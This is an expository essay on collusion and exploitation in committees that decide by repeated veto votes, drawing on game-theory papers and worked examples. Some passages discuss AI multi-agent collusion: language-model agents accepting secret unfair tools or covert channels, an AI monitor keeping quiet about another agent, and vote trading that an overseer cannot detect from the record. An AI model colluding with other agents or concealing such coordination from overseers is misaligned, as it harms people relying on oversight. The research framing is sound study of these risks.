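# Collusion and exploitation among agents that decide by veto over many rounds

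## Veto rules, and what changes when decisions repeat

A veto lets one member of a group stop a proposal, however the others vote. Under a unanimity rule, every member has a veto. Macé and Treibich (2023), in *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions*, give the example of the Council of the European Union, which uses simple majority for some decisions and unanimity for others. Some groups of AI agents also act only if no member with a veto objects.

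A veto lets one unwilling member stop something that everyone else wants. Macé and Treibich (2021), in *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power*, give a reason to accept this drawback: where nobody can enforce a committee's decisions, certain groups may need a veto before they will cooperate at all. In a single decision, the veto protects its holder well. When the same members decide repeatedly, each can also trade its veto or threaten to use it, which makes the protection harder to assess.

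### The basic model

A proposer chooses which proposal comes to a vote. Members then vote yes or no, and a rule sets how many yes votes the proposal needs, and whose. If it fails, the fallback determines what happens and what each member receives. Macé and Treibich set the fallback at 0 for everyone, so a proposal's payoff is positive for members who gain from it and negative for those who lose. In their model, proposals arrive at random instead of being chosen by a proposer, which keeps the voting separate from the question of who controls the agenda.

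The table below shows four invented proposals for a committee of three members, A, B and C, who each have a fallback of 0. The last three columns show the result when each member votes yes if and only if the proposal gives it more than its fallback.

| Proposal | A | B | C | Simple majority | Majority, with a veto for A | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +2 | −3 | passes | passes | fails |
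| 2 | −2 | +3 | +3 | passes | fails | fails |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | passes | passes | passes |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +5 | fails | fails | fails |

If each proposal comes up once, simple majority leaves A, B and C with 3, 6 and 1. Giving A alone a veto changes this to 5, 3 and −2, which helps A but leaves C below the fallback. Under unanimity each member gets 1 and nobody loses on any vote.

That safety greatly reduces the committee's total payoff. Each of the four proposals has a positive total payoff, and passing them all would yield 13, against 3 under unanimity. Macé and Treibich call a proposal good when its average payoff is at least zero and bad otherwise. Under most majority rules, sincere voters can pass bad proposals and reject good ones. Under unanimity they can still reject good proposals, but they cannot pass bad ones, because a proposal that hurts no member cannot have a negative average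 payoff.

The outcome can also depend on who proposes. If the committee holds a single simple-majority vote, A would put forward proposal 1 and collect 4, while C would put forward proposal 2 and collect 3. Under unanimity only proposal 3 can pass, so the choice of proposer makes no difference in this table. But it matters a great deal when the proposer can divide a gain as it likes. Suppose two members must agree on how to split 10 units, and each has a fallback of 0. A responder who considers only this round accepts any offer above zero, so the proposer keeps nearly everything.

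### Sincere voting in a one-shot game

A one-shot game is a single decision taken as if there were no earlier or later ones. Sincere voting means voting yes exactly when the proposal beats the fallback for oneself in this round, and in a one-shot game there is a simple argument for it. Suppose C faces proposal 1 under unanimity. C's vote matters only if A and B both vote yes, in which case C loses 3 by voting yes and nothing by voting no. Voting no therefore weakly dominates voting yes, meaning that it is never worse for C and is better in one case. By the same reasoning, voting yes weakly dominates voting no for a member who gains from the proposal.

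Some such condition is necessary because unanimity also allows a Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone) in which members reject a proposal they all prefer. If all three members vote no on proposal 3, which would benefit each of them, no member can get it passed by switching to yes alone. In Macé and Treibich's model, excluding dominated choices leaves sincere voting as the only equilibrium for every threshold from simple majority to unanimity.

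A member with a veto can guarantee itself at least its fallback payoff, however the others vote. It votes yes when the proposal gives it at least that much, and otherwise vetoes the proposal, which forces the fallback. This guarantee is weak if the fallback is poor. It covers only the member's own payoff, as the member estimates it, and doesn't protect people outside the committee.

The same logic applies in models with future rounds, though members compare different things. In *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), the players first vote on substitutes for the standing proposal, then take a final vote, which must be unanimous, on whichever proposal survives. Each voter can still block the agreement alone. But payoffs in the current period are the same whichever way the vote goes, so each voter considers only the position it would occupy next period, and a yes vote that looks foolish when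 each round is judged separately can be sensible once later rounds count.

### Repetition, patience and punishment

In a repeated game the members face the same kind of decision over many rounds, and each can make its vote depend on what happened earlier. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next round's payoff counts against this round's. A stream of payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on then has the average value

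(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

The factor 1 − δ gives a steady payoff of 1 per round a value of exactly 1. With δ = 0.9, a payoff ten rounds away counts for about 35 per cent of the same payoff today.

Now suppose the committee of three meets indefinitely under unanimity, and each of the four proposals is equally likely in every round. Sincere voting gives each member an average of 0.25 per round, because only proposal 3 passes. If everyone always voted yes, A, B and C would average 0.5, 1.25 and 1.5. All three would be better off, but each would sometimes have to approve a proposal that hurts it.

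The threat of a permanent breakdown can hold such an arrangement together. Everyone votes yes on everything, and if anyone ever votes no, all go back to sincere voting for good. The hardest moment for A is proposal 2. By voting yes A loses 2 now and keeps an average of 0.5 afterwards. By voting no it loses nothing now and averages 0.25 from then on. A therefore goes along if

−2(1 − δ) + 0.5δ ≥ 0.25δ,

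which works out at δ ≥ 8/9. B and C need less patience, 0.5 and about 0.71, so the arrangement depends on A, the member with the least to gain from it. The threat is credible because sincere voting is already an equilibrium of each single round, and nobody has to be talked into carrying it out.

A harsher breakdown, in which nobody ever approves anything again, would lower A's threshold to 0.8. No member can end that deadlock alone, but it requires members to keep rejecting proposals like number 3, which is the dominated behaviour of the silly equilibrium.

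This is a form of vote trading, in which members accept a proposal that hurts them now in return for others doing the same later or elsewhere. No one has to offer a trade or sign anything.

The general result behind the example is the folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Its versions differ in their technical conditions, but roughly, if the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided that some mixture of the available outcomes produces it and every player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. The theorem shows only which patterns are possible. It gives no reason to expect one over another, or to expect that a given group of agents will move from sincere voting to mutual approval.

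The threats above can fail if members know which round is last. If everyone votes sincerely in the final round, members cannot use that round to punish a refusal in the one before it, so they vote sincerely there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The threats work only if members do not know when their dealings will end, or if some round has more than one equilibrium, which members can use to reward or punish each other.

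### The floor under a fixed fallback

A veto keeps some of its force through all this. Let a member's fallback be worth f, the same in every round, and let the member vote no every time. Every proposal then fails and the member receives f in every round, so its average is

(1 − δ)(f + δf + δ²f + …) = f.

In an equilibrium, no member can gain by switching to another strategy. Since this strategy is always available, every equilibrium gives the member an average of at least f. The result requires no assumption about how patient the members are or what the others do.

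The floor applies to averages, though, and a patient member may accept a large loss in one round. The same argument applies from any later round onward. If the member expects an average of V from the next round on, the most it will give up now, compared with the fallback, is δ(V − f)/(1 − δ). For A in the example, with V = 0.5 and f = 0, that is 4.5 when δ is 0.9 and 49.5 when δ is 0.99. The more a veto holder values the future, the worse the single proposal it can rationally let through. The veto therefore puts a floor under the holder's long-run average but may not prevent one very bad decision.

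The floor depends on two conditions. First, the fallback must stay the same from round to round. If each decision becomes the next round's fallback, a veto only preserves the last vote's result. Second, the floor holds only in equilibrium, that is, among agents that would notice a losing strategy and drop it. If an agent keeps approving proposals out of habit or confusion, the others can push it as far below the floor as they like.

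If the fallback is fixed and at least one other member has a veto, the others can hold the member to f, but no lower, since that other member can block everything. The folk theorem then allows nearly every feasible division that gives each member more than their fallback, including very lopsided ones.

### Collusion and exploitation

Repeated veto games can go wrong through collusion or exploitation. Agents collude when they coordinate to gain by departing from the rule or from the interest of those they serve. In a veto committee, this typically means that the members waive their vetoes together and pass what the rule should have stopped. Exploitation is a lasting arrangement in which one member, by threatening to block decisions, takes most of the gain and holds another near the least it can be made to accept. Hammond et al. (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures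 of multi-agent AI into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Exploitation through a veto is closer to conflict.

A forbidden proposal passes only if every veto holder goes along with it, while a single member can obstruct. Adding veto holders therefore makes collusion harder and obstruction easier, at least if the new members are not copies of the old ones.

When collusion requires both partners' consent, one agent's refusal can prevent it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered language-model agents a secret tool, described as unfair to the other players, that switched on only if a chosen partner also consented. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a secret strategic hint, but only 3 per cent of its attempts produced a working alliance, because it chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97 per cent of cases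 and Claude refused every invitation. This protection depended on how the offer was worded. When the offer was neutral and didn't mention unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a secret communication channel every time.

In *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, Kwiek studies a committee that votes repeatedly between two alternatives until one reaches the required majority, while delay hurts everyone. The median voter determines the outcome under simple majority, but a supermajority requirement shifts that power to more extreme voters. Kwiek does not consider simple majority ideal either, because it ignores how strongly people feel.

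Unequal veto rights make the problem worse. In the bargaining model of *Voting and vetoing* (1996), members without a veto earn zero in every equilibrium. One possible reason is that every agreement needs the veto holder's consent, but members without a veto are replaceable. If one of them asks for a share, the veto holder can look for another who will accept less.

Giving everyone a veto removes that weakness but does not ensure a fair division. Two veto holders who split 10 units each round could settle on 5 and 5 or on 9.5 and 0.5, since both splits give each of them more than the fallback of 0. The member receiving 0.5 votes sincerely when it accepts, and it would gain from refusing only if refusal brought better offers later. Single votes can therefore look normal even when one member is exploiting the other. The stronger member's threat to veto becomes visible only when it rejects a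 split that would have benefited it.

### A definition of collusion, and who counts as a victim

Judging whether a group has colluded requires a baseline to compare its conduct with. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) uses partially observable stochastic games, in which several agents act over time and see only part of the situation. It compares two ways for all the agents to behave, a baseline π and an alternative π′. Given a set of at least two colluders and a separate, non-empty set of victims, π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if every colluder has a higher expected payoff under π′ and every victim has a lower one. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both π and π′ are Nash equilibria.

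In the committee of three, always voting yes makes A, B and C all better off than the baseline of sincere voting. If they are the only players, there is no victim, so the definition does not count this as collusion. Suppose there is also a player D, who has no vote, relies on the committee to stop harmful proposals, and loses 5 whenever proposal 1, 2 or 4 passes. Under unanimity, D loses nothing if the members vote sincerely. If they always vote yes, D loses 3.75 per round on average, more than the 2.5 that the three members gain between them. Always voting yes is then weakly collusive. With a return to sincere voting as the punishment, it is also strongly collusive if δ is at least 8/9.

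The strong version is a better guide to whether collusion will last, because no single member gains by leaving when it holds, but it is much harder to check. Zeng and Rudzicz test only the weak version, arguing that language models need not play equilibria.

Foxabbott and colleagues define collusion without secrecy or intention, which many accounts include, because the harm is the same without them. A commenter in the forum discussion *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* instead defends the dictionary meaning, a secret agreement, and gives the example of an AI monitor deciding whether to report unflattering facts about another agent. If the monitor keeps quiet, it cooperates with the agent and colludes against the person who relies on its reports. This resembles a veto holder letting a proposal pass. But secrecy seems a poor test for repeated voting, since members can trade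 vetoes openly while the record shows only yes votes.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object instead to defining collusion by payoffs, because they doubt that language models have coherent utilities to compare. They add that harm often falls on outsiders, and cite the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and no agent ended up worse off. Under their definition, a group colludes when its members have communicated, directly or through others, and all take actions that the operator regards as harmful. They count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so a silent exchange of votes can still qualify. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of cooperating agents, measures collusion by how much worse the system does on its intended objective than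 in normal operation. This is probably the most natural measure for a veto that exists to protect somebody outside the committee, because it captures D's loss directly.

Whether vote trading benefits the members depends on what they know about each other's preferences. Macé and Treibich (2024), in *Repeated Majority Voting*, find that repetition can make majority voting considerably more efficient, because members sometimes vote against their immediate preference for the group's long-term good. In their 2023 version of the model, everyone observes everyone's payoffs before each vote. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, assumes that voters trade with an anonymous partner whose preferences they do not know, and concludes that trades typically harm the group, with exceptions. A committee of similar agents with a long shared record is closer to the first setting,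 so its members may well benefit.

Those gains do not reassure D, because D relies on the members' refusals. Blocking a proposal is often wasteful by the members' own payoffs, which is why they would want to trade their vetoes. But if one member guards against overspending and another against leaks of private data, a trade between them lets an overspend through this week and a leak the next. Each member has then approved the kind of proposal it was there to stop.

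## How repeated votes let members trade their vetoes

The committee of three kept up mutual approval because its members would lose something if it broke down, and how much they would lose depends on the voting rule. A rule that works badly when members vote sincerely makes a breakdown worse for them, so it can support more cooperation. Macé and Treibich build a theory of repeated committee votes on this idea. The proposals in their model are separate, so what passes in one round does not change the fallback in the next.

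### An example in which only unanimity reaches the best result

Three members face two types of proposal. Type A gives one member 5, another 1 and the third −3. Type B gives one member 5 and the other two −1 each. Each member is equally likely to be in any position, and a share p of the proposals are type A. Both types give the three members a total of 3, so the committee does best by passing every proposal, which gives each member an average of 1 per round.

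In a one-shot game, neither type passes under unanimity, because each hurts at least one member. Under simple majority, type A passes because two members like it, and type B fails. Each member's expected payoff is therefore 0 under unanimity and p under simple majority.

Now let the committee meet indefinitely under unanimity and approve everything, with a permanent return to sincere voting as the punishment for a refusal. The member who stands to lose 3 is the hardest to keep in line. By voting yes it loses 3 now and averages 1 afterwards, while a no vote brings it 0 now and 0 from then on. It votes yes if

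−3(1 − δ) + δ ≥ 0, or δ ≥ 3/4.

Simple majority asks for less, since type A passes anyway and the members need only agree to pass type B. A member who would lose 1 from a type B proposal compares that loss, followed by 1 per round, with 0 now and p per round afterwards. It votes yes if

−(1 − δ) + δ ≥ δp, or δ ≥ 1/(2 − p).

When p = 0.8 and δ = 0.8, a member who loses 3 under unanimity gets −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 by voting yes, which is more than the 0 it gets by refusing. Under simple majority, a member who loses 1 gets −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 by voting yes and 0.64 by refusing. It therefore refuses, even though it would lose only a third as much.

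Deadlock explains the difference. If cooperation fails under unanimity, nothing passes again and each member loses 1 per round. If it fails under simple majority, type A proposals still pass and each member loses only 0.2 per round. With δ = 0.8, a permanent loss per round that starts next round is equivalent to losing four times that amount today, because δ/(1 − δ) = 4. The threatened loss is therefore 4 under unanimity, which exceeds the sacrifice of 3 that cooperation requires, but only 0.8 under simple majority, which is less than the required sacrifice of 1.

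The table shows the highest average payoff per member possible in equilibrium when p = 0.8, under Macé and Treibich's assumptions about strategies.

| Discount factor | Unanimity | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | 0 | 0.8 |
| From 0.75 to just below 0.833 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.833 and above | 1 | 1 |

Unanimity is risky here. Members who are slightly too impatient get nothing, while simple majority would have given them 0.8. Patient members can also end up with nothing, since sincere voting remains an equilibrium and they may never start to trade. Unanimity has the advantage only if p is above 2/3. With p = 0.5, simple majority needs a δ of only 0.667, because its members would lose half of what they have in a breakdown.

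### The largest loss a member will accept

In the general model, proposals can be of more than two types. The result of each vote depends on one member, the pivot. If members are ranked from the one who gains most from the proposal to the one who loses most, the pivot is the member who completes the number of votes needed to pass it. Under unanimity, the pivot is the last member in the ranking, who has the most reason to object.

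Macé and Treibich write κ for the largest loss that the prospect of future rewards can persuade the pivot to accept:

κ = δ/(1 − δ) × (best equilibrium payoff − worst equilibrium payoff).

The best and worst equilibria limit what the committee can promise the pivot or threaten it with. In the example with δ = 0.8, κ is 4 under unanimity. It is 0 under simple majority because the best and worst equilibria then both yield 0.8.

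The formula is circular, because the two payoffs themselves depend on κ. If members will accept larger losses, the committee can pass more proposals that are worth passing, which raises the best payoff. It can also carry out more damaging punishments, which lowers the worst. Let H(κ) be the best payoff and L(κ) the worst that the committee can reach when members accept losses up to κ. The true κ is then the largest number that satisfies

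(1 − δ)κ = δ[H(κ) − L(κ)].

A loss limit κ is called a fixed point if, when members accept losses up to κ, the resulting difference between reward and punishment is just large enough to justify accepting losses up to κ.

L is also limited, because a pivot that dislikes a harmful decision will take part in it only for a later reward, and that reward makes the punishment milder. In the worst equilibrium, the committee therefore makes a harmful decision only when the harm is greater than the required reward.

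The best equilibrium follows a cutoff rule. The committee takes the decision with the higher total payoff unless the pivot would lose more than κ from it, in which case the pivot's preference prevails. The cutoff κ rises with the members' patience, δ. If δ is below a first threshold, members can only vote sincerely. Above a second threshold, the cutoff never matters, and the committee can take the best decision every time. Between the two, members trade some vetoes but keep them for the decisions that would hurt them most.

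A similar pattern appears where no voting rule is binding. Maggi and Morelli's *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006), which Macé and Treibich call the closest work to their own, studies countries whose joint action has an effect only if all of them take part. Each country therefore has a veto in effect. At the best equilibrium, all countries act whenever the number in favour exceeds a fixed threshold, so the group has an unwritten supermajority rule for when to waive the veto. This threshold depends only on how many countries are in favour, whereas κ measures how much the pivot loses. On a type B proposal, where one member gains a lot and two lose a little, a rule requiring two members in favour would block the action, but patient members who follow the cutoff rule would approve it.

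### When unanimity is the best rule

To compare voting rules in general, Macé and Treibich simplify the payoffs. Each member receives θ, a common value drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, plus a personal bias multiplied by α. The same list of biases, with an average of 0 and a minimum of −1, is shuffled at random among the members each round. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the members differ.

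Suppose there are three members, their biases are −1, −0.2 and 1.2, and α is 0.5. Passing every proposal with θ above 0 would give the highest average payoff, 0.25. Sincere voters pass a proposal only if θ is at least 0.1 under simple majority, or at least 0.5 under unanimity. If this threshold is Δ, the average payoff from sincere voting is (1 − Δ²)/4, which is 0.2475 under simple majority and 0.1875 under unanimity.

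For hurdles up to 0.5, members start to trade when δ passes 1/(1 + Δ) and reach the best result at 1/(1 + 0.75Δ). In between,

κ = 4[Δ − (1 − δ)/δ].

Members can trade more easily under unanimity than under simple majority. Trading starts at a δ of 0.667 and is complete at 0.727 under unanimity, compared with 0.909 and 0.930 under simple majority. Unanimity becomes better than simple majority at about 0.714 and remains the single best rule until simple majority matches it at 0.930. Macé and Treibich prove that such a range exists whenever α is at most 0.5. If members differ more than that, the worst-off member may have to accept such large losses that a supermajority short of unanimity does better.

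In this example, unanimity beats simple majority by at most 0.0025 per round, or 1 per cent, when the members trade vetoes, and does worse by 0.06 when they do not. To choose unanimity for this gain alone, a designer would have to be very sure that the members are patient enough to trade.

The claim for unanimity has also become less prominent. The 2023 abstract gives a rationale for the unanimity rule, while in the 2024 version, *Repeated Majority Voting*, Macé and Treibich refer to super-majority rules. Macé's website lists a further update from July 2026, with an invitation from the *Review of Economic Studies* to revise and resubmit.

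### What a unanimous vote reveals

Members who trade vetoes can vote yes whenever their own loss is at most κ, so a yes vote is weak evidence that a member likes the proposal. With δ = 0.8 and unanimity, every proposal in the first example passes by three votes to none, including type B proposals that hurt two of the three members. Macé and Treibich show that, under any of the majority rules they study, every good proposal can pass unanimously if members are patient enough.

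Unanimous approval is a sign that the members as a group do not lose, but a poor sign that each of them gains. At the best equilibrium, a bad proposal passes only if the pivot would gain more than κ from it. Another member must then lose more than κ and votes no, so the vote is not unanimous. Unanimous approval is no evidence of how the proposal affects an outsider such as D, who relies on the members to refuse.

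Consensus can become more common as members grow further apart. Under unanimity with δ = 0.7, raising α from 0.45 to 0.5 increases the share of proposals that pass from 32 to 39 per cent. Greater differences make sincere voting less productive, so members fear a breakdown more. As a result, κ rises faster than the losses they have to accept.

Vote trading is hard to detect from the voting record. When it works perfectly, nobody refuses a good proposal and nobody has to punish a refusal, so an overseer who sees only the votes cannot distinguish such a committee from one whose members agree. To tell the two apart, the overseer would need an independent estimate of what each proposal was worth to each member.

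### Unequal members

Macé and Treibich assume that members are equal in advance, so that each expects the same share of gains and losses. The example is sensitive to this assumption. With p still at 0.8, suppose one member is in the −3 position in half of all type A proposals instead of a third, and in each of the other two positions in a quarter. Its average payoff from passing everything falls from 1 to 0.2, and the δ it needs under unanimity rises from 0.75 to about 0.94. If it is in the −3 position in more than about 54 per cent of type A proposals, it loses on average and won't stay in the arrangement, however patient it is.

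Real committees often contain parties or blocs with lasting interests. Macé and Treibich speculate that members could still trade within a bloc, or that blocs could trade with each other, if their positions are similar enough. Unanimity makes such trades difficult, because even the least favoured member has to find the arrangement worthwhile.

### Who bears the punishment

The theory also assumes that members respond to past decisions and not to how each person voted, so everyone suffers after a refusal, including those who kept their word. Macé and Treibich defend this assumption as a reluctance to single people out. By contrast, Epple and Riordan (1987), in *Cooperation and punishment under repeated majority voting*, stress that strongly held norms for punishing defectors can make a wide range of allocations stable.

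Punishing individual members would change how the two rules compare. In the earlier example with p = 0.8, δ = 0.8 and simple majority, suppose the other two members respond to a refusal by forming a permanent bloc that passes exactly those proposals that benefit the two of them taken together. The outcast then averages −2/3 per round and each bloc member 4/3. The threat is credible if a bloc member that departs from this plan becomes the next outcast, and it is strong enough to make everyone approve type B. Simple majority then also reaches the best result.

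Under unanimity, the other members cannot punish the outcast in this way, because it can veto anything that would hurt it. They can deny it every gain, but it gains nothing under deadlock anyway. The advantage of unanimity in the example therefore depends on the members punishing each other collectively.

Another assumption is that each member votes as if its own vote decided the matter. This assumption matters under simple majority because, if all three members vote yes, no single member can change the result, so switching to no would not harm the others. Under unanimity, each vote does decide the matter when the others approve.

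Some of the equilibria behind κ also rely on spite, meaning that members are rewarded later for rejecting a good proposal or passing a bad one. Macé and Treibich also test the case without spite, where sincere voting is the harshest punishment. The three-member example does not change, because neither rule allows a harsher punishment there. In the simplified model with α = 0.5, unanimity needs a δ of 0.889 instead of 0.727 to reach the best result, and the range in which it is uniquely best moves from 0.714–0.930 to about 0.870–0.976. Their general ranking of the rules still holds, but members must be more patient.

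### When payoffs are private

The assumption that everyone sees everyone's payoffs matters more. Members have to recognise when a proposal is worth a sacrifice and know whether a refusal broke the arrangement. Macé and Treibich find that a little uncertainty does no harm. *Preference Intensities in Repeated Collective Decision-Making* (Drexl and Kleiner, 2014) considers the other extreme, where two members each know only their own payoff.

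The analysis covers all voting rules that can depend on past decisions and on what the members report about their payoffs. One such rule passes a proposal if at least one of the two members likes it, unless the other spends one of a limited number of vetoes. Members would save their vetoes for proposals they strongly dislike, so a veto would reveal strong opposition. This rule looks like a clear improvement on simple voting.

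Simple voting is often at least as good as more complex rules. Drexl and Kleiner require that each member do best by reporting honestly, even if it learns the other's current payoff. Under a standard condition on how payoffs are distributed, no rule that meets this requirement and always follows the members when they agree beats the best simple voting rule. If payoffs are also distributed symmetrically around 0, the same is true of every rule that meets the requirement and does not use chance, even if it sometimes overrides the members when they agree. Both results hold however patient the members are.

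Without money, members can be kept honest only by making them give up later influence in return for more influence today. Suppose payoffs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the members disagree about a proposal with a joint payoff of s. After subtracting the future value that honest reporting uses up, passing the proposal adds −s to expected welfare. The ideal rule would therefore favour the disputed proposals with the lowest joint payoff. But honest reporting also requires that a higher payoff never makes a proposal less likely to pass, so the best compromise is to ignore how strongly the members feel.

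With two members, a simple voting rule either requires both to vote yes, which gives each a veto, or passes a proposal with one yes vote. When payoffs are symmetric, the two rules do equally well because disputed proposals are worth 0 on average. Two members with symmetric payoffs who vote sincerely under mutual vetoes already do as well as any deterministic rule in this class allows, and on average they would gain nothing by trading vetoes.

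This seriously limits the theory of traded vetoes but does not refute it. It applies to two members, and Drexl and Kleiner leave larger committees as an open problem. It also relies on a strict honesty requirement. They note that Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) get arbitrarily close to the best result by linking many identical decisions, if members are very patient and hold correct beliefs about the distribution of each other's payoffs. When payoffs are private, successful trading therefore depends on members' beliefs about each other as well as their patience.

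Even then, the gains may not stay evenly shared. In *From Equals to Despots*, Carrasco and Fuchs study groups that repeatedly choose a joint action while each member privately knows which action it prefers. Very patient members can come close to the best result but never reach it. The optimal scheme keeps members honest by shifting future influence between them, until one member has all of it and the group adopts that member's favourite action. A member with a veto and a fixed fallback could presumably leave such a scheme once it promised less than the fallback, which would put some limit on how unequal the members' influence could become.

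Private information also gives members a reason to refuse. In the bargaining model of Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), each of two responders privately knows what it would receive if talks broke down. Under unanimity, a responder benefits if others believe it can do well without an agreement, so it has an incentive to reject the first proposal to signal this. Under majority rule, the same reputation is a disadvantage. A committee that trades vetoes would then struggle to interpret a refusal, which could be a breach, an honest objection to a very large loss, or an attempt to get better terms. If it punishes every refusal, it will sometimes destroy cooperation needlessly.

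### Deviations by a whole group

The equilibrium tests above check whether one member gains by breaking the arrangement, but several members might also break it together. Under unanimity, if members cannot pay each other, a group can only block a proposal, which any of its members could do alone. Under simple majority, two members can outvote the third. The bloc described above gives each of them 4/3 per round, more than the 1 they get from full cooperation, so they might form it without waiting for anyone to refuse.

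Ali and Liu (2020), in *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games*, study such joint deviations in general. They define a convention as a shared understanding of what the group will do after every possible history. A convention is stable if no coalition can ever make all its members better off by departing from it for one round, given how the others will respond. Coalition members can act together within a round but cannot commit to staying together in later rounds.

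If everyone sees who did what, coalitions make little difference, and the folk theorem still holds for patient groups. The group can deter a coalition by choosing one of its members as a scapegoat and threatening to punish that member as if it had acted alone. The scapegoat then refuses to join, so the coalition never forms. This requires that no two members have equivalent preferences, because a group cannot punish one of two such members without punishing the other. If members can make payments that everyone sees, the group can punish whoever gains least after the payments.

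In their example, a member with a veto can end up with nothing, even though no division can pass without its consent. Three members divide one unit in each round, and any division needs the consent of member 1 and of either member 2 or member 3. In a one-shot game, member 1 takes everything. Suppose the convention in the repeated game gives members 2 and 3 half each, but gives member 1 everything in all later rounds after any deviation. If member 1 then offers member 2 the whole unit, member 2 can accept and get nothing afterwards, or decline and get half a unit in every round. Member 2 declines if δ is at least 1/2.

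Secret payments reverse this result. With δ = 0.8, member 1 could secretly pay member 2 three units to break the convention, if it can raise the money. Member 2's average rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Member 1 loses 2 in that round but takes the whole unit in every later round, so its average rises from 0 to 0.4. If member 3 could see the payment, the group could deny member 1 those later gains. When the payment is secret, the coalition can always share its profit so that every member comes out ahead, which leaves no scapegoat whose losses would prevent the deal. Ali and Liu prove that veto holders then take everything in games of this kind, however patient the members are. Members without a veto get zero, as in *Voting and vetoing*.

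A stable arrangement must give every coalition that can pay its members in secret at least the total it could secure if everyone else tried to hold it down. Ali and Liu prove this for games with the same options in each round, but the argument seems to carry over to the average payoffs of a committee with changing proposals. Suppose that pairs in the committee with type A and type B proposals can make secret payments, but the full committee cannot. Under simple majority, each pair can secure a joint payoff of 8/3 per round by passing whatever benefits them jointly. Each member belongs to two of the three pairs, so all three pairs can receive this much only if the members' payoffs total at least 4. The proposals yield at most 3, so no arrangement is stable. Under unanimity, a pair can secure only 0 because the third member can block everything, and patient members can go on trading their vetoes.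 Giving every member a veto therefore also protects vote trading against splinter groups, which makes it harder for an outsider to rely on the members falling out.

If the full committee can make secret payments too, threatening deadlock no longer works. Whenever a type B proposal comes up, the member who gains 5 can pay each of the other two members 2, so all three finish the round with 1 instead of 0. Members then have less need to trade votes over time, since they can buy each other's approval for each proposal.

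## How one veto holder can gradually take everything

So far, a blocked proposal has left the members with the same fallback in every round. In many committees, though, each decision stays in force until the members replace it, so it becomes the fallback for the next vote. Supreme court opinions and some resolutions of the United Nations Security Council work this way. At the United Nations' founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, delegates of the smaller countries feared that a right to block decisions would let its holders impose their own. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) shows how this can happen when the fallback changes in this way and only one member holds a veto.

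### A slide in small steps

Three members, A, B and C, divide a fixed sum, say 100 units, in every round, with no last round. Only A holds a veto. In each round, a random draw selects one member to propose a division, with equal probability for each. The proposal passes if A and at least one other member vote for it. If it fails, the last division stands for another round. Members care only about their own shares and have the same discount factor δ. Each votes yes if the proposal is worth at least as much to it as keeping the last division, counting later rounds.

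Nunnari looks for equilibria in Markov strategies, which depend on the current fallback but not on how the committee reached it. He constructs one for every δ below 1 and every starting division. In this equilibrium, the proposer gives something to at most one partner and leaves the third member with nothing. B and C always need A as their partner, while A can choose whichever of them will vote yes for a smaller share.

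The table follows one possible path with δ = 0.75, using an invented order of proposers.

| Round | Proposer | A | B | C | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 40 | 40 | 20 | – |
| 1 | B | 30 | 70 | 0 | A and B |
| 2 | A | 65 | 0 | 35 | A and C |
| 3 | B | 65 | 35 | 0 | A and B |
| 4 | A | 82.5 | 0 | 17.5 | A and C |
| 5 | C | 82.5 | 0 | 17.5 | no change |
| 6 | A | 91.25 | 8.75 | 0 | A and B |

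From round 2 on, whenever A proposes, it takes everything from whichever of B and C has something, keeps half, and gives the other half to the one who has nothing. When B or C proposes, it claims everything that A does not hold. A's share never falls again, because once B or C has nothing, A vetoes any cut to its share.

In round 1, A votes for a proposal that reduces its share by 10 units. At the starting division, A would have to give C 50 units to win its vote, so A could keep no more than 50 under its own proposal. Once C has nothing, A has to give it only 35 and can keep 65. A therefore accepts a smaller share now so that it can win C's vote with fewer units later, although its vote would look like a concession to anyone who considered only round 1.

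### Why the partner asks a premium

Suppose B holds some units and C holds none. If C cared only about the current round, it would have no reason to oppose a proposal that gave everything to A. But C has a one-in-three chance of proposing in the next round, when it could take everything B holds. Helping A to a larger share would leave less for C to take, so C wants compensation for its support.

The price follows from a short calculation. Let p be what each unit in B's hands is worth to C at the start of a round, before chance picks the proposer. Let h be what a unit is worth to C if C holds it when the round's vote is over, including everything that follows. If C refuses an offer, it gets nothing now and faces the same prospects next round, which is worth δp. A offers just enough to match that. C therefore ends up with δp if A proposes, with δp if B proposes and keeps its units, and with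 h if C itself proposes. Each case has a probability of one third, so

p = (δp + δp + h)/3, which gives h = (3 − 2δ)p.

For each unit it takes from B, A must therefore give δp/h = δ/(3 − 2δ) units to C. This amount is 0 when members care only about the present and approaches 1 as δ approaches 1. Because it stays below 1, A gains every time it proposes.

The next table starts from the division after round 1, when B and C together hold 70 units. It shows how long A needs to bring that total below 1 unit, and B and C's combined average payoff per round, discounted at their own δ.

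| δ | Price per unit | Proposals A needs | Rounds this takes on average | Average for B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 12 | 56 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 7 | 21 | 46.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 15 | 45 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 143 | 429 | 35.5 |

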